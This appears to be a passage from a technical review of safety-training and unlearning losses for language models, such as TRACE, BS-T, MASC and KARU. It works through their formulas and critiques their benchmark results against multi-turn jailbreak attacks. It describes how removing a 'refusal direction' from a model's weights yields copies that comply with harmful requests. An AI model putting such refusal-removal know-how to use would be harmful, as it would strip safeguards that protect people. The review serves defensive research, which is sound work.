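English is an easy guess, so this example proves little by itself. For a broader test, the researchers sampled many answers from the original model and sorted them by likelihood. Another language model then rated how close each one was in meaning to the answer the model was supposed to forget, and the most likely answers were rated closest. Answers from the NPO-trained model scored only slightly lower, but still considerably higher than answers from a model that had never trained on those authors.

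During training, both gradient ascent and NPO at first made the most likely of the sampled answers even more likely. Gradient ascent later damaged the model so badly that those answers became unlikely, whereas NPO kept them likely. NPO's stability, which is its main advantage over gradient ascent, therefore also preserves the paraphrases.

### Adding the alternatives to the target

Their token-level remedy, BS-T (the BS stands for bootstrapping), replaces the single unwanted token $y$ in the loss with a mixture:

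$$t=(1-\lambda)\,e_y+\lambda\,q$$

Here $e_y$ puts all the weight on $y$, and $q$ is the model's current prediction restricted to its $k$ most likely tokens and rescaled to sum to 1. Training raises the cross-entropy between this target and the model's prediction. When the mixing coefficient $\lambda$ is 0, BS-T is ordinary gradient ascent. The researchers tried $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.6 and $k$ from 5 to 50.

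The sequence-level remedy, BS-S, samples up to five whole answers per question from the model and adds them to the forget set. It can do this once before training or repeatedly during training.

The table compares both remedies with older methods, all used with a retain loss. The TOFU columns show a single score from 0 to 1 for Llama 3.1 8B, which combines forgetting and remaining ability. Their percentages give the share of authors to be forgotten. The WMDP and MMLU columns show Zephyr 7B's accuracy in per cent.

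| Method | TOFU 1% | TOFU 5% | TOFU 10% | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 64 | 45 | 58 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 27 | 28 | 43 |
| NPO | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 27 | 30 | 44 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 29 | 27 | 55 |
| BS-T | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 26 | 28 | 52 |
| BS-S | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 26 | 27 | 54 |
| Retrained without the authors | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 | – | – | – |

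Gradient ascent is the most informative comparison for BS-T because the two differ mainly in BS-T's mixed target. On WMDP the two forget about equally well, but BS-T keeps nine more points on MMLU. The advantage over the best older methods is much smaller. NPO does as well as BS-T when the model has to forget 10% of the authors, and RMU roughly matches BS-S on WMDP.

Both remedies made the paraphrases less likely. The probabilities of the original answer and of the most likely sampled answers fell steadily throughout training, and a judge model rated the new answers as more natural and less similar to the originals.

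BS-S would need changes before anyone used it to teach refusal. A model with some safety training refuses most harmful requests, so its most confident samples would be refusals. Adding them to the forget set would train the model not to refuse. Li, Wang and colleagues tested BS-S on invented biographies, news, books and dangerous knowledge, where this problem hardly arises.

### A margin over the competitors

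Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, also compare the unwanted token with its likeliest alternatives, but they want the alternatives to win. In its simplest form, their method, MASC, computes a margin for each token $y$ of a text in the forget set:

$$m=\log\frac{p_y}{\sum_{v\in S}p_v}$$

The set $S$ contains the $k$ most likely tokens other than $y$. If $S$ contains both other words in the three-word example, the margin for "Sure" is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The loss is zero when the margin is below a threshold and grows in proportion to the excess when it is above. Training stops once the margin is low enough at a chosen share of positions in a small sample of the forget set.

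When the margin is too high, a training step lowers the logit of $y$ and raises the logits of its competitors, with the most likely competitor raised the most. In the three-word example, this is exactly the direction of gradient ascent, and "Certainly" receives three quarters of the increase. Unlike gradient ascent, MASC stops changing the logits as soon as "Sure" no longer dominates.

This makes sense when the harm lies in the exact words, as with a copyrighted passage. Suppose the original token has a probability of at most 0.5 at 90 of the 100 positions in a passage. The model then reproduces the whole passage with a probability of at most $0.5^{90}$, or about one in $10^{27}$. Di Gennaro and colleagues acknowledge that this bound does not control paraphrases.

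On TOFU with Llama 2 7B, MASC took 88 seconds, while six other methods took between 305 and 983. The model's score on material it should keep rose slightly, from 0.63 to 0.67. But on the news articles in MUSE, the score for retained knowledge fell from 54.9 to 23.1.

The forgetting also persisted after compression to 4-bit precision, which can bring back text that a model seemed to have lost. After compression, a verbatim recall score on the Harry Potter books stayed at 0.9 for MASC but rose from 0 to 71.3 for SimNPO.

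For harmful advice, the same loss could be useless. If "take" dominates in the answer about the sister's diary, MASC makes "grab" more likely.

### TRACE and its training data

TRACE, which shares four authors with BS-T, applies a similar mixed target to harmful answers. On the safe response, it uses cross-entropy and weights each token according to the evidence of refusal in that token and those after it. On the rejected response, it raises the cross-entropy at selected positions, with likely alternatives included in the target. It also adds a gradient-norm penalty in place of a retain set. In tests on five models, Li and colleagues report lower attack success with TRACE than with any of the seven other training methods they tried.

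The training data consist of 400 single-turn harmful requests, each with a safe response and a rejected one. The safe responses are short and repetitive, with a median length of 14 words and only 222 distinct refusals. The rejected response is empty in 21 examples, so the erasure loss has no effect on them.

### The erasure loss step by step

The loss first chooses positions in the rejected response. For each token $y_j$, it computes the change in log-probability since training began:

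$$\delta_j=\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})$$

It then selects up to $k$ positions with the largest values, where $k$ is normally 10. At the start of training, the model and its reference are identical, so every value is zero and the choice is arbitrary. Later, the rule tends to pick the tokens that training has suppressed least.

Those tokens need not be harmful. Suppose that training has cut the probability of "diary" from 0.5 to 0.1, but that of "the" only from 0.90 to 0.85. The values of $\delta_j$ are −1.61 and −0.06, so the rule ranks "the" above "diary". Li and colleagues acknowledge that the gap does not show whether a token is harmful. It directs the penalty to whatever remains likely, which may be useful when a harmful word has escaped suppression. But common words may also remain likely because they are needed in all kinds of text. ATWU instead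 reduces the weight of tokens that stay likely despite the penalty.

The selection also limits how many positions in a long answer the loss can act on. The three smaller models were trained for ten passes over the data, so the loss acted on at most 100 positions in any answer. The two 27-billion-parameter models were trained for two passes, so their maximum was 20.

At each selected position, the loss builds a set from the rejected token and the $k$ tokens that the model currently rates as most likely. It mixes the two parts of the target much as BS-T does, with a coefficient of 0.5:

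$$s_j=0.5\,e_{y_j}+0.5\,q_j$$

Here $q_j$ is the model's prediction rescaled within the set. During each training step, the loss treats this target as fixed.

Finally, the loss adds up the cross-entropies at the $n$ selected positions and puts the result through a logistic function:

$$\bar\ell=\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_j \text{CE}(s_j,\pi_\theta),\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(0.5\,\bar\ell-1)$$

The loss falls as the cross-entropy rises, so training moves the model's prediction away from the target. The strength of this push is proportional to $\sigma(1-0.5\,\bar\ell)$, which is about 0.65 when $\bar\ell$ is 0.8 and 0.02 when $\bar\ell$ is 10. The push therefore weakens once the selected tokens are unlikely, much as in SimNPO.

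### When the alternatives still gain

For example, at one position the rejected token has a probability of 0.5, two alternatives have 0.3 and 0.1, and one token outside the set has 0.1. The rejected token and its alternatives make up the set, which has a total probability of 0.9, so the rejected token's share is 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. Its mixed target is half of 1 plus half of 0.56, or 0.78. Each alternative's target is half of its share.

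The table compares a step of size 1 on the logits with the same step for a one-token target, leaving out the logistic factor.

| Token | Before | Mixed target | Change in logit | After | Change with one-token target | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 0.50 | 0.78 | −0.28 | 0.40 | −0.50 | 0.33 |
| First alternative | 0.30 | 0.17 | +0.13 | 0.37 | +0.30 | 0.44 |
| Second alternative | 0.10 | 0.06 | +0.04 | 0.11 | +0.10 | 0.12 |
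| Remaining token | 0.10 | 0 | +0.10 | 0.12 | +0.10 | 0.12 |

The mixed target still raises the logits of both alternatives, though by less than the one-token target. Much of this improvement comes from lowering the rejected token's logit less. If the mixed-target step were 1.8 times as long, it would lower that logit by 0.50, as the one-token target does. The first alternative would then reach 0.42, close to the 0.44 it reaches with the one-token target.

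Li and colleagues derive the general condition in an appendix. Let $m$ be the total probability of the set, including the rejected token, and $\lambda$ the mixing coefficient. For an alternative with probability $p$, the gradient on its logit is proportional to

$$p\left(\frac{\lambda}{m}-1\right)$$

A training step lowers the logit only if $m$ is smaller than $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the rejected token and its listed alternatives must together hold less than half of the probability.

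That can happen when the text could continue in many ways. Suppose the rejected token has a probability of 0.10, two alternatives have 0.10 and 0.05, and 75 other tokens have 0.01 each. If the set contains only the first three, $m$ is 0.25 and a step lowers all three logits. The effect on the alternatives is still slight. The first falls from 0.10 to about 0.095, while the second stays at 0.05 because the probability it gains from the rejected token offsets its lower logit.

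In fluent text, however, a model's ten most likely next tokens usually hold well over half of the probability. As $m$ approaches 1, the mixed target becomes equivalent to the one-token target at half strength, and the alternatives gain probability as they do under weaker gradient ascent. A larger $k$ brings $m$ closer to 1 because it adds tokens to the set.

"Erasing the alternatives" is therefore a misleading description of what the loss does at most positions. Li and colleagues write that the loss is not guaranteed to lower the probability of every alternative, or even the total probability of the unsafe ones, and they did not measure those probabilities after training. Their theorem about attacks in conversations assumes that the unsafe alternatives have become less likely. They also note that the listed alternatives can include safe tokens, which a safety method should not suppress.

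The same condition applies to BS-T in its basic form. Li, Wang and colleagues state in a theorem that the mixture adds $\lambda q$ to the gradient on an alternative's logit, although their proof subtracts it. The plus sign is correct for the loss they minimise, but adding $\lambda q$ reverses the upward push only if $\lambda q$ is large enough, so the steady fall they measured must have a further cause. This could be the retain loss, or an option to smooth $q$ before mixing, which gives unlikely alternatives a larger share of the target.

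TRACE also suppresses alternatives at the start of an answer through its cross-entropy loss on the safe response. The loss raises the probability that the answer begins with "I" or "Sorry", which lowers the probability of both "Sure" and "Certainly". It helps less directly in the middle of a harmful answer, because the training data contain no refusals that follow a harmful opening.

### Changing the number of positions and alternatives

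Li and colleagues tested several values of $k$ on Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over seven kinds of attack that spread a harmful request across a conversation, and separately for two of them, STAR and RACE. The first row is TRACE without the erasure loss.

| $k$ | All seven attacks | STAR | RACE | Other five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure loss | 34.91 | 48.00 | 22.89 | 34.69 |
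| 0 (NPO instead) | 38.65 | 56.00 | 31.56 | 36.59 |
| 5 | 37.59 | 60.67 | 60.67 | 28.36 |
| 10 | 27.14 | 43.33 | 18.89 | 25.55 |
| 15 | 39.22 | 65.33 | 65.33 | 28.78 |
| 20 | 46.60 | 63.33 | 63.33 | 39.90 |
| 30 | 57.06 | 72.67 | 73.78 | 50.60 |

Only $k = 10$ gives a better overall average than using no erasure loss. The researchers chose this value for their main experiments after seeing results on the same benchmarks, so some of its lead over the neighbouring values may be luck.

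The STAR and RACE figures are identical at 5, 15 and 20. STAR has 150 test items and RACE has 450, and their results are far apart at 0 and 10, so three exact matches look more like a copying error than a coincidence. Without these two attacks, the pattern is smoother. Values of 5, 10 and 15 all improve on the 34.69% without erasure, and 10 is only about three points better than 5 and 15.

With $k$ at 20 or above, the model is less safe with the erasure loss than without it. At 30, attack success is close to the original model's 59.87%, and the MMLU score is nearly back to its original level. This is strange, because training still includes the loss on safe responses, which lowers attack success to 34.91% without any erasure. The rise in $m$ may contribute, but a weaker form of gradient ascent would not obviously undo the rest of the training.

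The experiment can't identify the cause, because $k$ controls several things. Raising it from 10 to 20 doubles both the number of positions the loss can select and the number of likely tokens in each target. It also changes the scaling of the loss slightly, from 10/11 of the average cross-entropy to 20/21. Setting $k$ to 0 changes more, because it replaces the whole erasure loss with NPO. A direct test of the effect of suppressing the alternative tokens would keep the same ten positions and set only the mixing coefficient to zero, but Li and colleagues kept that coefficient at 0.5 throughout.

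## October 2026: giving earlier tokens credit for later evidence of refusal

W-DOOR's weights can miss an early word such as the "I" in "I cannot help". TRACE tries to correct this by giving each token of the safe response credit for later evidence of refusal. It penalizes only the rejected response.

### A copy of the model that doesn't refuse

W-DOOR scores tokens by comparing two models, one of which it has to train. Li and colleagues instead compare the original chat model with a refusal-ablated copy. They make the copy using a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in their internal representations. Comparing the model's representations of harmful and harmless requests reveals this direction, and removing it from the weights leaves a model that mostly complies with harmful requests.

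People already publish such copies of popular open models. Li and colleagues downloaded one for each of the five models they trained, and used it only to score tokens. The advantage of token $y_j$ in a safe response is

$$r_j=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})-\log\pi_{\text{abl}}(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})$$

An advantage of 1.0 means that the original model is about 2.7 times as likely as the ablated copy to write the token. Words such as "with" should score close to zero. Much of the text after "I cannot" should also score close to zero, because even base models tend to continue a refusal once it has begun, and the ablated copy probably does too.

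### Adding up the later advantages

TRACE then replaces each advantage with a discounted return:

$$G_j=r_j+\lambda G_{j+1}$$

The calculation works backwards from the last token, whose return is its own advantage. With the discount $\lambda$ at 0.5, an earlier token's return is its own advantage plus half of the next token's, a quarter of the one after that, and so on. With $\lambda$ at 0, every token's return is its own advantage.

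Suppose the three words of "I cannot help" have advantages of 0.6, 1.0 and 0.2.

| Token | Advantage | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| help | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| cannot | 1.0 | 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.20 | 1.10 |
| I | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.10 | 1.15 |

"I" now ranks above "cannot". An increasing function of the advantage alone, such as W-DOOR's exponential, could not produce this order, because "I" has a lower advantage (0.6) than "cannot" (1.0). Clipping the scores can at most produce a tie.

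The general condition follows from subtracting $G_{j+1}$ from both sides of the definition. A token outranks the next one exactly when

$$r_j>(1-\lambda)\,G_{j+1}$$

In the example, the advantage of "I" is 0.6, which only just exceeds 0.5 × 1.10, or 0.55. If it were 0.5, "cannot" would still have the higher return. A token with no advantage of its own can never have a higher return than a neighbour whose return is positive.

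The scores in the earlier W-DOOR example, 0.18, 3.47 and −0.29, are far from meeting the condition. Their returns are 1.84, 3.33 and −0.29. The value for "I" rises from about a twentieth of the value for "cannot" to more than half, so the sum can raise an early word's relative value without making it the highest.

In theory, adding up these ratios could count the same credit twice. In the analysis by Rafailov and colleagues, the log-ratio between the best possible model and its starting point already includes the change in expected future reward. If the original model were the best refuser that training could make from the ablated copy, the advantage of "I" would already include its credit for making "cannot" possible, and the sum would add that credit again. Nobody has shown that the two models are related in this way. Li and colleagues treat each ratio as an immediate reward, which is a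 reasonable guess, but experiments are needed to show whether it works.

### From returns to weights

Returns vary with the length of a refusal and the size of its advantages, so TRACE standardises them within each response:

$$\hat A_j=\text{clip}\left(\frac{G_j-\text{med}(G)}{\text{MAD}(G)},\,-3,\,3\right)$$

Here med is the median, and MAD is the median distance from the median, multiplied by 1.4826 to make it comparable with a standard deviation. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Li and colleagues chose medians because the refusals are short, so one or two extreme tokens would dominate an average.

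For the three smaller models, the weight based on the return is $1+\tanh(\hat A_j/5)$. The tanh function flattens large values, so this weight always lies between 0.46 and 1.54. A second factor slightly reduces the weight of predictable words on which the two scorers agree:

$$c_j=1-0.5\,\frac{p_j}{1+p_j}\,e^{-|r_j|}$$

where $p_j$ is the token's probability under the original model. TRACE multiplies the two and rescales the results to average 1 within the response. The table continues the example, assuming that the original model gives each word a probability of 0.5.

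| Token | Return | Standardised return | Weight from return | Second factor | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1.15 | 0.67 | 1.13 | 0.91 | 1.30 |
| cannot | 1.10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.19 |
| help | 0.20 | −3 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.51 |

Before rescaling, TRACE also multiplies all the weights in a response by two shared factors and clips the most extreme weights in each batch of two responses. The shared factors cancel in the rescaling, except where they change which tokens get clipped. Li and colleagues found that varying the factors made little difference.

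With $\lambda$ at 0, the same calculation gives final weights of 1.00, 1.17 and 0.82. The extra weight on "I" therefore comes from "help", while the weight on "cannot" barely changes. The weight on "help" falls steeply because the other two returns are close together, which makes the MAD tiny. Without clipping, "help" would score −12.

The second factor can also undo the new ranking. If the original model gave "I" a probability of 0.9 and "cannot" only 0.02, "cannot" would narrowly rank first again, even though its return is lower.

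The final weights $w_j$ multiply an ordinary cross-entropy loss on the refusal:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_j w_j\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})$$

Because the weights average 1, they redistribute training among the words without changing the nominal total. The push on a word's logit is $w_j(1-p)$, where $p$ is now the word's probability under the model being trained. If the model already opened with "I" 95% of the time, the push on "I" would be only 0.065 despite its high weight.

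Li and colleagues replaced the 5 inside the tanh with 1 for the two 27-billion-parameter models, making the weights much more uneven. The weights in the example would then be 1.81, 1.18 and 0.005, so the model would learn almost nothing from "help".

### The effect of the discount

The clearest evidence for using the returns comes from varying $\lambda$ on Llama 3.1 8B with everything else fixed. Li and colleagues used the same seven conversational attacks as in their tests of the erasure loss. In five, another model writes each message in response to the target's replies. The other two replay fixed messages from a dataset. The table gives average attack success rates in per cent.

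| $\lambda$ | All seven | Five adaptive attacks | Two replayed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.55 | 51.70 | 23.18 |
| 0.1 | 39.24 | 46.65 | 20.73 |
| 0.5 | 27.14 | 29.93 | 20.17 |
| 0.7 | 37.36 | 43.35 | 22.39 |
| 0.9 | 40.26 | 46.36 | 25.03 |

Raising the discount from 0 to 0.5 cuts the overall average by more than 16 points, a large gain for a change that needs no extra data or model. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the adaptive attacks. The discount has little effect on the replayed conversations.

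The peak at $\lambda = 0.5$ is suspiciously sharp. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.7 loses about ten points, although the weights should change only gradually with $\lambda$. Li and colleagues chose 0.5 on these same benchmarks, so some of its lead may be luck, as with the choice of ten positions for the erasure loss. The results for individual attacks are also uneven. RACE, one of the adaptive attacks, succeeds 18.89% of the time at 0.5, 47.80% at 0.7 and 28.75% at 0.9.

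### What happens without the weights

The other comparisons on the same model are harder to interpret.

| Training | Average success of the seven attacks |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 59.87 |
| Ordinary cross-entropy on the refusals | 60.29 |
| DPO | 58.91 |
| DPO plus the weighted refusal loss | 41.25 |
| TRACE without the weighted refusal loss | 50.37 |
| TRACE with $\lambda=0$ | 43.55 |
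| TRACE with two identical scorers | 42.08 |
| TRACE | 27.14 |

The rise from 27.14% to 50.37% probably doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting. In Li and colleagues' objective, the weighted loss is the only loss on safe responses, so deleting it removes all training on refusals along with the weights.

The improvement in DPO has a similar problem, because Razin and colleagues found that plain cross-entropy on the preferred response can also prevent the damage DPO sometimes does to refusal. A fair test would compare DPO plus weighted cross-entropy with DPO plus unweighted cross-entropy. Plain cross-entropy achieved nothing on its own here, so it is less likely to explain a fall of almost 18 points, but it might work better in combination with DPO than either does alone. Adding weighted cross-entropy to DPO lengthened training only from 1.53 to 1.56 hours.

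Using the original model as both scorers comes closest to removing only the weights. Every advantage and return is then zero, so the weight from the return is 1 for every token. The average is 42.08%, slightly better than the 43.55% with $\lambda$ at 0. Taken at face value, this means that weighting tokens by their immediate advantages doesn't help and that the whole benefit comes from adding up later advantages.

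However, the two runs differed more on each type of attack than they did on average. On the replayed attacks, the success rate was 37.20% with identical scorers and 23.18% with immediate advantages. On the adaptive attacks, it was 44.04% and 51.70%, respectively. Immediate advantages therefore seem to have helped considerably in fixed conversations but hurt against attackers who adapt, and the two effects roughly cancelled in the averages.

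The run with identical scorers was also faulty. One of the shared factors divides by the variation in average advantage between the responses in a batch, which is zero when every advantage is zero. Li and colleagues partly blame this normalisation problem for the weaker result. The second factor still gives predictable words up to a quarter less weight than others, so the weights were not quite uniform. The 15-point gap between this run and full TRACE is therefore suggestive, but not a clean estimate of the weights' value.

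### Credit or position?

Even if the returns do help, they may not do so by assigning credit. Discounted sums favour early tokens whatever the advantages are, because an early token has more tokens after it. If every token has the same positive advantage, the first return in a response of $N$ tokens exceeds the last by a factor of

$$\frac{G_1}{G_N}=\frac{1-\lambda^N}{1-\lambda}$$

At $\lambda=0.5$ this is always less than 2, but standardisation can magnify it. If the three words in "I cannot help" had identical advantages and probabilities, their final weights would still be 1.19, 1.05 and 0.77, in the same order as before. A shared advantage of 5 would give almost the same weights as one of 0.05, because standardising removes the scale.

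A typical refusal in the training data has 14 words. If 14 tokens had equal advantage, the first would get a weight of 1.34, the sixth 1.29 and each of the last five about 0.55. Position alone therefore does little to single out the first word. It mainly reduces the weight of the ending, which in many refusals is a polite offer to help with something else.

Neither relevant control distinguishes between the two explanations, because setting $\lambda$ to 0 and using identical scorers each remove both the credit for later words and the effect of position. The sweep over $\lambda$ is also compatible with either explanation. Position could still account for the poor result at 0.9, because after standardisation the 14 equal tokens would have weights from 1.23 down to 0.66, a smaller spread than at 0.5 despite the longer horizon.

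Two direct tests would keep $\lambda$ at 0.5 and either give every token the same advantage or shuffle the real advantages within each refusal. If attack success stayed near 27%, the refusal-ablated scorer would be unnecessary. Li and colleagues acknowledge the bias towards early positions but ran neither test.

Position can matter by itself in other kinds of training. *GRPO-λ* (2025) tried several weighting schemes in reinforcement learning for reasoning, including some that weight each token by its position, and all of them improved on the standard method. Extra training on the opening would also help against TRACE's test attacks, because the model writes the beginning of each reply itself in these conversations. A stronger tendency to open with a refusal would be useful there even if the method had assigned no credit correctly.

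The return is also limited as a measure of credit because it follows only the one answer in the training data and does not average over other ways the text could have continued. Suppose a refusal begins "OK I cannot help" and the two scorers give "OK" the same probability. The advantage of "OK" is then zero, but its return is 0.58, well above the 0.20 for "help". That return is high only because "I cannot" happens to follow "OK" in this answer, even though "OK" leads to compliance far more often than to refusal.

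The training data can't correct this because every safe response in it goes on to refuse, so "I" is never followed by "would start with the drawer". Li and colleagues subtract the median return within each response, but this doesn't estimate what the model would do next from a given point.

### Other ways to assign credit

One alternative is to score partial answers. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) describes an earlier method, RED, which applies a reward model after each token and credits the token with the change in score. A good enough reward model would score "OK" according to what usually follows it, but judging a response often requires seeing all of it. The paper's own method, DATC, uses the reward model's gradient instead. At each position, it compares the direction that would raise the reward with the direction in which training would push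 the token, and uses the comparison to give the token more or less credit. It also limits how far the result can depart from equal credit.

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, also derive token rewards from a gradient, but their aim is to forget facts. They begin with the divergence between the model in training and an ideal model that never learned the fact. Its gradient has the same form as the update in reinforcement learning, with a reward for token $v$ of

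$$r^*=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ideal}}(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)}$$

This is again a log-ratio between two models. The ideal model doesn't exist, so the method, KARU, keeps only the sign of the log-ratio. When the model answers a question about something it should forget, KARU gives −1 to tokens that state the fact and +1 to tokens of refusal. In "Stephen King's first published novel is Carrie", the penalty is meant for "Carrie". KARU reverses the signs for questions whose answers the model should keep.

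Xu and colleagues isolated the effect of these rewards by adding them to RULE, a method with one reward for the whole response. They used two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, on Llama 3 8B. The scores measure how much of the correct answer still appears in the model's output, so lower is better.

| Test of forgotten facts | PPO, one reward | PPO, token rewards | GRPO, one reward | GRPO, token rewards |
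|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in blanks | 34.5 | 24.2 | 32.7 | 23.1 |
| Answering questions | 22.2 | 20.0 | 23.7 | 17.6 |
| Adversarial prompts | 34.2 | 39.0 | 41.1 | 36.2 |
| Average | 30.3 | 27.7 | 32.5 | 25.6 |

The token rewards improve the average under both algorithms, but under PPO they make adversarial prompts more effective. KARU's update, as Xu and colleagues write it, also applies each reward only at its own token, so the words leading up to "Carrie" receive none of it. This suits a fact that a single name reveals, but it doesn't give the "I" before "cannot" any credit for the refusal that follows.

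PEAR, from February 2026, does look ahead. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, designed it for models that first imitate written solutions and then learn by reinforcement from their own. It weights each token by how plausible the rest of the written solution is for the model in training:

$$G_t=\gamma^{T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}{\pi_\beta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}$$

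Here $\pi_\beta$ is the model that wrote the solution, $T$ is the solution's length and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. If the model in training would rarely continue the way the solution does, there is little point in teaching it the words that lead to that continuation.

Like TRACE, PEAR works backwards through a single written response, but it could give the opposite result on a refusal. Suppose the model that wrote "I cannot help" gave "cannot" a probability of 0.8 and "help" 0.5, while the model in training gives them 0.2 and 0.4. Without a discount, the weights are 0.2 for "I", 0.8 for "cannot" and 1 for "help". "I" gets the least weight because the model in training rarely goes on to refuse. This would be counterproductive for safety training, since the models that most need to learn to refuse would learn least from the opening.

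PEAR's discount also favours late tokens. If the two models agreed on every token and $\gamma$ were 0.9, the first of 14 tokens would get about a quarter of the weight of the last.

PEAR works well in its own field. After the same reinforcement learning, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model prepared with PEAR solved 38.3% of a set of logic puzzles on the first attempt, compared with 13.1% when prepared with ordinary imitation. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also got strong results from a simpler version that gives the whole solution a single weight, so the benefit doesn't depend entirely on weighting tokens differently.

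### Evidence that comes later in a refusal

TRACE assumes that evidence of refusal extends beyond the first word or two. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. It also uses the refusal direction, but adds it to the model's representations instead of removing it, which produces a teacher that refuses everything, including harmless requests.

To find the words that matter, they had the teacher refuse 160 harmless requests, eight times each. At every position, they compared the teacher's probabilities with the original model's and gave one vote to each of the 200 tokens with the largest log-ratios. The 50 tokens with the most votes became the safety tokens.

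The tokens that Li, An and colleagues select depend on how much of each refusal they include. When they use only the first token of each response from Qwen 2.5 7B, the top choices are words such as "I", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately". With seven tokens, the top choices become words such as "illegal", "unethical" and "harmful". They describe this as a shift from how to begin refusing to why to refuse. A method that scores only the opening would miss these later words, but their presence does not show that the opening deserves credit for them. SafeSteer trains the model to match the teacher's probabilities for the 50 selected tokens wherever they might occur in the model's own answers, and it gives earlier tokens no credit for later ones.

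With 100 harmful requests and no ordinary examples, this method cut the average attack success rate across seven sets of harmful requests from 4.59% to 1.48% on Qwen 2.5 7B, but only from 3.75% to 3.54% on Llama 3 8B. The seven sets contain mostly direct requests, which the models already refused nearly every time, so these figures can't be compared with those for TRACE's conversations.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) also uses a teacher's refusals to train a student, but gives every token its own weight. Each weight is a measure of the teacher's confidence multiplied by a measure of how far the student departs from the teacher's choice. Words that express the refusal get higher weights than the rest, but both measures concern only the current position. An "I" on which teacher and student agree would therefore get little weight, even if much of the later text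 depends on it.

The quality of these token scores depends on the quality of the text researchers use to compute them. When Li, An and colleagues had the original Llama 3 8B write the responses instead of the teacher, the selected tokens were mostly line breaks. Training on them raised attack success on one benchmark, JailbreakBench, from 1% to 75%. TRACE avoids this failure by scoring refusals that are already written.

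## 2022 to 2026: protecting general ability with retained examples or gradient penalties

Safety training changes parameters that the model also needs for ordinary text. The usual protection is to add a second loss on a retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}+\mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The coefficient $\mu$ sets the weight of the retain loss, which is computed on ordinary examples. This loss has two common forms. Cross-entropy, as in Safe Unlearning and DOOR, trains the model to reproduce the answers in the retain set. A divergence term, as in the 2023 method of Yao, Xu and Liu, penalises differences between the model's predictions and the reference model's on those examples.

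Suppose the reference model gives the next word of a retained recipe a probability of 0.7, and unlearning has cut this to 0.5. Cross-entropy raises the word's logit with a gradient of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and keeps raising it after the probability is back at 0.7. The divergence term has a gradient of only 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, which falls to zero at 0.7. This term restores the old predictions without adding anything new, but it has no effect until unlearning has changed them.

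Neither form does much to protect a model's ability on text that differs from the retained examples. A retain set of recipes and letters may do little for arithmetic. Chang and Lee studied this problem in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, a 2025 case study of models that must forget named entities. In their paper on TRACE, Li and colleagues cite it as evidence that the effect of a retain loss depends on how researchers choose the examples. The finding that retained sentences work better when they share the grammar of the forget set also supports this conclusion.

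A retain loss can also be too weak. In *Direct Token Optimization*, Lee, Liu and Xiong (2025) reran the method of Yao, Xu and Liu on TOFU's invented authors. They measured the remaining ability of Llama 2 7B on a scale from 0 to 1, using questions about the other invented authors, real authors and general facts. The score was originally 0.63. It was 0.62 after the model had forgotten 1% of the invented authors, but 0.32 after it had forgotten 5%. The forget loss was gradient ascent, which does not weaken during training, so the retain loss had to counteract it throughout. Llama 3.2 1B kept a score of 0.59 in the same test, but it also kept most of the answers it was supposed to forget.

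### Giving retention priority

When training minimises the sum of two losses, a large drop in one can outweigh a smaller rise in the other. *GRU* (2025) instead allows a training step to remove knowledge only if the step preserves performance on the retained data. It enforces this constraint by changing the direction of the gradient.

*Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) also prioritizes retention. It adapts PCGrad, an older technique that removes the part of one task's gradient that opposes another's, and introduces a stricter method, SAGO. SAGO compares the forget and retain gradients element by element and gates them so that the combined update does not work against retention.

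A model with two parameters shows how projection and element-wise gating differ. Suppose the best direction for forgetting is (3, 1) and the best direction for the retained text is (−1, 2). Their inner product is −1, so a step towards forgetting slightly worsens performance on the retained text. Projection removes the part of the step that opposes the retained-text direction, leaving (2.8, 1.4). A simple element-wise gate drops the change to the first parameter, where the two directions have opposite signs, leaving (0, 1).

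The table gives the inner product of each step with the best direction for each of four purposes. A step helps a purpose if the number is positive and harms it if the number is negative. Texts A and B are ordinary texts outside the retain set, whose best directions are (−1, 0.5) and (0, −1).

| Step | Forgetting | Retained text | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (3, 1) | 10 | −1 | −2.5 | −1 |
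| Projected (2.8, 1.4) | 9.8 | 0 | −2.1 | −1.4 |
| Gated (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |

Projection keeps nearly all of the forgetting, but it protects the retained text only because harm through one parameter cancels a benefit through the other. The two effects do not cancel for text A, which depends on the parameters in different proportions. The gate protects both the retained text and text A, but it prevents most of the forgetting. Neither method protects text B, and projection increases the harm to it. Giving retention priority therefore makes better use of the retained examples, but it does not ensure that text they leave out is protected.

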